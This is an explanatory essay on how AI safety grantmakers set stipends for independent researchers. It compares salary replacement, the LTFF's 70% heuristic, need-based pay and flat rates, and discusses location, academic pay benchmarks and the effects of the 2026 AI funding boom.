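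Bailey also had help from AI Safety Support, an organisation that coached people entering the field. It helped him draw up his study plan, which he refined with people at the labs where he hoped to work. He found he could skip much of the mathematics he had expected to study first. AI Safety Support also handled some of the administration, including giving him a card to pay for tutoring and compute. This kept that money tax-free, and he didn't have to worry about setting aside tax during the year.

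The organisation advised Bailey again when he joined MATS before the grant had ended. MATS paid its own stipend, so he would have been paid twice for the same work if he had counted those weeks towards the grant. He planned to make up the time afterwards, and to repay the money if he couldn't.

Offering several rates of pay for the same work is risky, because the lowest figure shows the funder how little the applicant might accept. Bailey reduced this risk by saying that he might turn down 50%. An applicant should leave out any figure they couldn't live on.

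Another option is to keep the rate of pay constant and vary the amount of work. An applicant with a rate of $100,000 a year could offer these three versions:

- **$50,000:** six months to run the first experiments and write up the results.
- **$75,000:** nine months, with time to repeat the experiments on a second model.
- **$110,000:** twelve months, with $10,000 of compute for larger experiments.

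A funder with little money can choose the six-month version without cutting the researcher's annualised pay, but the grant will run out sooner. When someone suggested that funders pay people for three months at a time, one fund manager objected that many grantees would spend much of that time looking for jobs, and expected to lose some researchers to universities and companies. The six-month version therefore needs enough money to cover the wait for another grant.

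Grantees disagree about whether a funder should offer less than the full request. One grant applicant said they would much rather receive 30% of a budget than nothing. Another commenter thought funders should pay in full or reject the application, because an underfunded project was likely to disappoint them. Whether a partial grant is useful depends largely on what the money is for. An applicant can run fewer experiments with 30% of a compute budget, but 30% of a stipend may not cover their housing.

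Grantees may also feel unable to refuse a poor offer from a funder they will need again. One fund manager gave this as a reason to avoid underfunding people. Stating a minimum in the application makes refusal easier, because the funder knows which amounts are too low before making an offer.

Researchers who request too little may be able to correct this even after the grant begins. A manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund encouraged grantees who thought their pay was too low, in absolute terms or compared with similar work elsewhere, to ask for more. The manager wrote that the fund might not agree to every increase but would never hold the request against anyone.

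## Salary replacement or a modest stipend

Funders disagree about whether a stipend should be based on a researcher's counterfactual earnings, meaning what they would earn in the job they would otherwise take. Salary replacement sets the stipend at or near that amount, so that moving into AI safety costs the researcher little. A modest stipend instead provides enough to live on while doing the work. The LTFF's 70% heuristic fell between the two.

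A funder could also pay by need, starting from each applicant's living costs, or pay a flat rate for each level of seniority. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical applicants who would all spend a year on the same project. The first is a software engineer in San Francisco who has two children and is new to AI safety. The second is a new graduate in the same city. The third lives in Warsaw, has two children, and has done AI safety research for six years.

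| Rule | Engineer | Graduate | Warsaw researcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full salary replacement | $250,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 | $440,000 |
| 70% of counterfactual earnings | $175,000 | $84,000 | $49,000 | $308,000 |
| Need, including tax | $130,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 | $250,000 |
| Flat rate by experience in the field | $70,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 | $250,000 |

Paying by need costs the same here as paying a flat rate, but the engineer could not live on the flat rate. Under every other rule, the person with the most relevant experience gets the least.

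### The case for replacing a salary

In 2023, Caleb Parikh argued for paying grantees well in the appendix that set out the 70% heuristic. He wrote that many LTFF grantees could easily take jobs in technology or finance, and that some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs. Grants also lacked the benefits and security of a job. He expected that lower offers would push some grantees into industry, where they would do less good.

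A stipend set at 70% of a $400,000 salary would be $280,000. Alexander Turner, one of the fund's best-paid grantees, was due only $220,000. Oliver Habryka, the manager who suggested that amount, started from industry pay minus 30%, but also thought self-employed people should get roughly 20–40% more to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Together, the two adjustments give 84–98% of an industry salary. Much of the extra money goes on things an employer would have paid for, so the grant replaces less of the salary than those percentages suggest. Without the second adjustment, a 70% grant is worth only about 50–58% of the salary to the person receiving it.

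The $400,000 figure is relevant only to people who could get such a job. In 2023, the founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, based partly on how many people Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind turned down. Many of those rejected could still join large software companies, so the pay they could get elsewhere was high, but probably well below $400,000. EA Funds gives a PhD and a secure job as examples of what applicants fall back on when they can't get funding in time.

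A fund manager could allow for this by weighting the salary of each possible job by the applicant's chance of getting it. If an applicant has a 10% chance of a $400,000 lab job and would otherwise earn $150,000, their expected earnings are $175,000. The 70% heuristic then gives a stipend of $122,500, less than half the $280,000 it would give based on the lab salary alone.

Paying people according to the lab job they could take also rewards them for getting the offer. One LessWrong commenter similarly objected to hiring safety researchers just to keep them out of capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. The commenter expected such hiring to lead more people to try to enter capabilities work.

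It is harder to tell how many good people a low offer drives away. One effective altruism organisation said salary had not often been a deciding factor in its hiring. But people who wanted more money may never have applied, and someone in the same discussion worried that candidates cared more about pay than they admitted.

### Who can afford a low stipend

In 2022, Jackson Wagner asked how people lived on grants and wondered whether grants were viable for someone mid-career who wanted a stable home for a family. A new graduate might happily take a one-year grant to develop a career. Apollo's founder thought almost nobody with a family or work experience would take the risk of independent research. He also thought women were less willing than men to take that risk, though he said his evidence was anecdotal.

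Savings also matter. In one online discussion of independent research, a commenter had just resigned from a job and had about three years' runway. Another, who was unhappy in academia, was waiting for a financial safety net before trying anything "remotely brave". Steven Byrnes, who had a full-time job and children, wrote about alignment in his spare time for about a year before he applied to the LTFF. The fund rejected him, but another funder made an offer a few months later, so he never had a gap in his income. He described combining the hobby with his job and children as exhausting.

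Much of this evidence concerns insecurity, which higher annual pay only partly fixes. A funder with $150,000 could pay a researcher that amount for one year or $75,000 a year for two. A parent who can live on $75,000 a year may well prefer the two-year grant, but one whose household needs $110,000 couldn't accept the lower rate for any length of time.

The access argument therefore supports paying by need more directly than it supports salary replacement. A childless engineer with large savings would otherwise earn a high salary but could manage on a low stipend. A parent leaving a teaching job would otherwise earn a low salary and may need more than 70% of it, or even more than 100%. The drawback of paying by need is that the funder has to ask about children, health and savings, and decide which costs are reasonable.

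### The case for a modest stipend

Most newcomers have not yet shown that they can do the research, and a high stipend makes each unsuccessful attempt more expensive. High stipends also leave a fund more vulnerable when donations fall. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the field, Habryka wondered whether funders should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people. He was very unsure, partly because growing concern about AI might bring in more money, or more researchers willing to work for less.

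Some donors also compare stipends with what the money could do elsewhere. A commenter on the LTFF's April 2023 report wrote that the $100,000 one person might receive for six months of AI safety work could treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda. That is $200,000 a year, far above the fund's usual rate. But by the same estimate, half the stipend could still treat 25,000 patients, so someone who objects on these grounds probably disagrees more about the cause than the pay. The commenter also attributed the disagreement to different branches of effective altruist thought.

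Another worry is that high pay attracts people who mainly want the money. Independent researchers have little supervision, and Habryka wanted to avoid paying people who had applied because they could get away with doing little. A commenter under *Remuneration in effective altruism* said they would doubt the altruism of anyone who refused to work for less than $150,000 a year. Someone replied that such a person might want to donate the money.

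*The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* (EA is effective altruism) argues that low pay helps to select people who share an organisation's values, because accepting it is a sacrifice. One commenter objected that many people in the wider nonprofit world would accept low pay without being very committed to effective altruist principles. The objection seems right for grants as well, because accepting $50,000 is weak evidence of commitment from someone who would otherwise earn $35,000.

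Another commenter was happy to pay people $100,000 or $125,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, but didn't want anyone who required more than $250,000 to have much influence over research directions. But the commenter acknowledged that people may rule out badly paid fields before they learn why the work matters.

Grantees get freedom as well as money. In 2021, John Wentworth reported that he set his own research agenda, spent about a day on each grant application and would make about $90,000 that year. He called it "an awesome job". The LTFF later gave him $180,000 for a year, so his satisfaction at $90,000 doesn't show that he would have stayed at that rate. Freedom is worth less to people who would rather have colleagues. Apollo's founder thought many researchers strongly preferred working in an organisation and got more done there.

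### Academic pay as the benchmark

A commenter under the LTFF's April 2023 report asked why the fund based stipends on industry pay when so many grantees were doing academic-style research, and pointed to the University of California's salary scale. One reply was that much of what professors get from their jobs is prestige, tenure and the power to "tyrannize" their graduate students, whereas the LTFF could offer only money.

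The same person looked up a computer science professor at Berkeley, who earned over $300,000 before any consulting income. Someone else found an assistant professor there who earned about $150,000. A fund manager pointed out that famous professors were a poor comparison because most grantees were at the level of graduate students, postdocs or early-career professors. The manager considered early-career humanities professors a poor comparison too. The university's pay scale also covers ten campuses, many in cheaper places than Berkeley.

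Basing stipends on academic pay would therefore not always lower them. A grantee comparable to the assistant professor earning $150,000 could have asked for more than most LTFF grantees received. People at the level of doctoral students would get less.

One AI safety research group offered assistants about $35,000 a year. It defended the rate by saying that academia paid similar amounts and that the assistants would also get mentorship and training. A doctoral student earning about $40,000 replied that low pay was worth accepting for a degree recognized worldwide, which the group couldn't offer. Many independent researchers get neither a degree nor a supervisor, so they have a stronger reason to ask for more than a doctoral student's pay.

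### Location and seniority

The 70% heuristic is based on local salaries, so two co-authors doing the same work could get $140,000 in one city and $42,000 in another. Part of this gap reflects differences in the cost of living, and a funder can support more research by paying less where costs are lower. One advocate of research hubs outside expensive cities said that $150,000 a year could pay three top Eastern European professors to work full-time "and be happy about it".

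Another commenter replied that offers have to match what people could get elsewhere as well as cover living costs, and that funders shouldn't rely on people accepting far less than they could earn in other jobs. The advocate answered that few people in Eastern Europe could find such well-paid work. That may be true of most professors, but a Polish engineer working remotely for an American company might earn several times the local salary. A manager who looked only at Polish employers would underestimate what this engineer was giving up.

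A local rule can also pay people to move somewhere expensive. If the lower-paid co-author moved to the other city, their stipend would rise by $98,000. If their living costs rose by only $50,000, they would have more to spend even if the move didn't improve the research.

A flat rate avoids this, but the funder then has to decide what experience counts towards seniority. If only AI safety research counts, an engineer with fifteen years' experience starts on a newcomer's pay, which makes the access problem worse. If industry experience counts too, pay starts to follow outside earnings again.

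### What the higher rate has to buy

A budget of $1 million pays 20 researchers for a year at $50,000 each, or about eight at $120,000. The higher rate is the better use of the money only if the work of the average researcher it funds is more than about 2.4 times as valuable as that of the average researcher funded at the lower rate.

Longer hours alone are unlikely to make that much difference. For hours alone to do so, someone who would work 40 hours a week on the higher stipend would have to work fewer than 17 on the lower one. More money can free up some time, though. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student at Stanford, said that a $40,680 LTFF grant let him spend more time on study and research instead of part-time jobs.

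The ratio more plausibly arises because the best applicants refuse the lower rate. Suppose the eight best applicants would each produce five units of value and everyone else would produce one. At $120,000, all eight accept and produce 40 units. At $50,000, the fund can support 20 researchers. If five of the eight accept, they produce 25 units and the other 15 researchers produce 15, for the same total of 40. The lower rate does better if six or more accept, and worse if four or fewer do.

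The fund could do better still by paying $120,000 only to the three researchers who would refuse $50,000, and $50,000 to everyone else. It could then afford all eight plus seven others, for a total of 47 units. But if applicants know about this policy, all eight have a reason to say they would refuse $50,000.

The example also assumes the fund knows who the best eight are. Apollo's founder thought this was hard to predict and argued for funding more people, which favours the lower rate.

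The LTFF's cases are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of pay. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and he worked on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable patterns inside language models. It also funded Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the paper that came out of this work. Linch Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded to work on sparse autoencoders.

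A senior figure in technical AI safety strongly disputed Zhang's description of the independent work. They thought Anthropic's research, published around the same time, was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on.

If Zhang was right about the hires, some grantees could get lab jobs by the time their grants ended. But the grants may have helped them develop the skills for those jobs, so the salaries they could have earned elsewhere when they applied for the grants could have been much lower. The hires also don't show whether the same people would have done the work for $50,000 a year, or whether $120,000 would have attracted someone better. A funder could even count the hires as losses if the stipend was meant to keep people out of industry.

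Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for a stipend of $71,000. Zhang and colleagues considered this substantially less than he could otherwise earn and less than people with similar skills are paid. They thought his past videos had been surprisingly valuable, but he had gone about a year without releasing a new one. His case shows that some valued people will work for much less than they could earn, but it doesn't show how common such people are.

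A better test would compare similar applicants who received different offers, including those who turned the money down. In 2023, the LTFF had no public data on what became of the people it had paid to learn new skills, though it was planning evaluations with outside groups.

### How the AI boom has changed the question

Top lab pay has risen far beyond Parikh's $400,000. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Seventy per cent of that would be about $44 million a year, more than the LTFF gave away in its entire existence. Very few grant applicants have offers close to this, but a funder that pays a percentage of outside earnings needs a cap. Sanders and Schneier argue that scientific institutions should prioritise collaborative, mission-driven structures instead of competing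 for talent with enormous salaries.

Some people turn down jobs at AI labs even when no one else offers them matching pay. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise to govern AI as the labs draw professors and students away from universities. But a professor who declines a lab job still has a university salary to live on, which an independent researcher lacks.

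Philanthropy has become a better-paid alternative to research. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, December 2026) describes funders with new AI wealth trying to recruit nonprofit staff for far more than their employers could pay. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators 2% of the funding that donors allocate to them, which it expects to be slightly less than industry salaries but more than almost any other pay in the nonprofit sector. A researcher who could become a grant evaluator may therefore be able to earn a lot elsewhere, even without a lab offer.

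Funders also expect to have much more money. *Closing the LTFF* describes interest in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and thinks the field has too few organisations that can use the money.

Grant assessors are scarce too. A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were assessing AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving had rejected or delayed some promising proposals because it lacked the staff to evaluate them properly.

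If a fund is limited by how many applicants it can assess, paying each researcher more need not reduce the number it supports. A fund that has $1 million but can assess and approve only eight researchers would spend $400,000 at $50,000 each and leave $600,000 unused. It could support the same eight people at $120,000 each, so the higher rate wouldn't need to make them 2.4 times as valuable. That ratio still applies to a fund with more good applicants than it can afford, which may be true of the Transformative AI Fund until it raises more.

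The new money may not last, or even arrive. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading labs are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that some of the largest safety donors are heavily invested in AI. One commenter thought the chance was probably at least 10%. A crash like that would probably reduce both lab salaries and grant budgets, so funders would face less competition for researchers but have less money to pay them.
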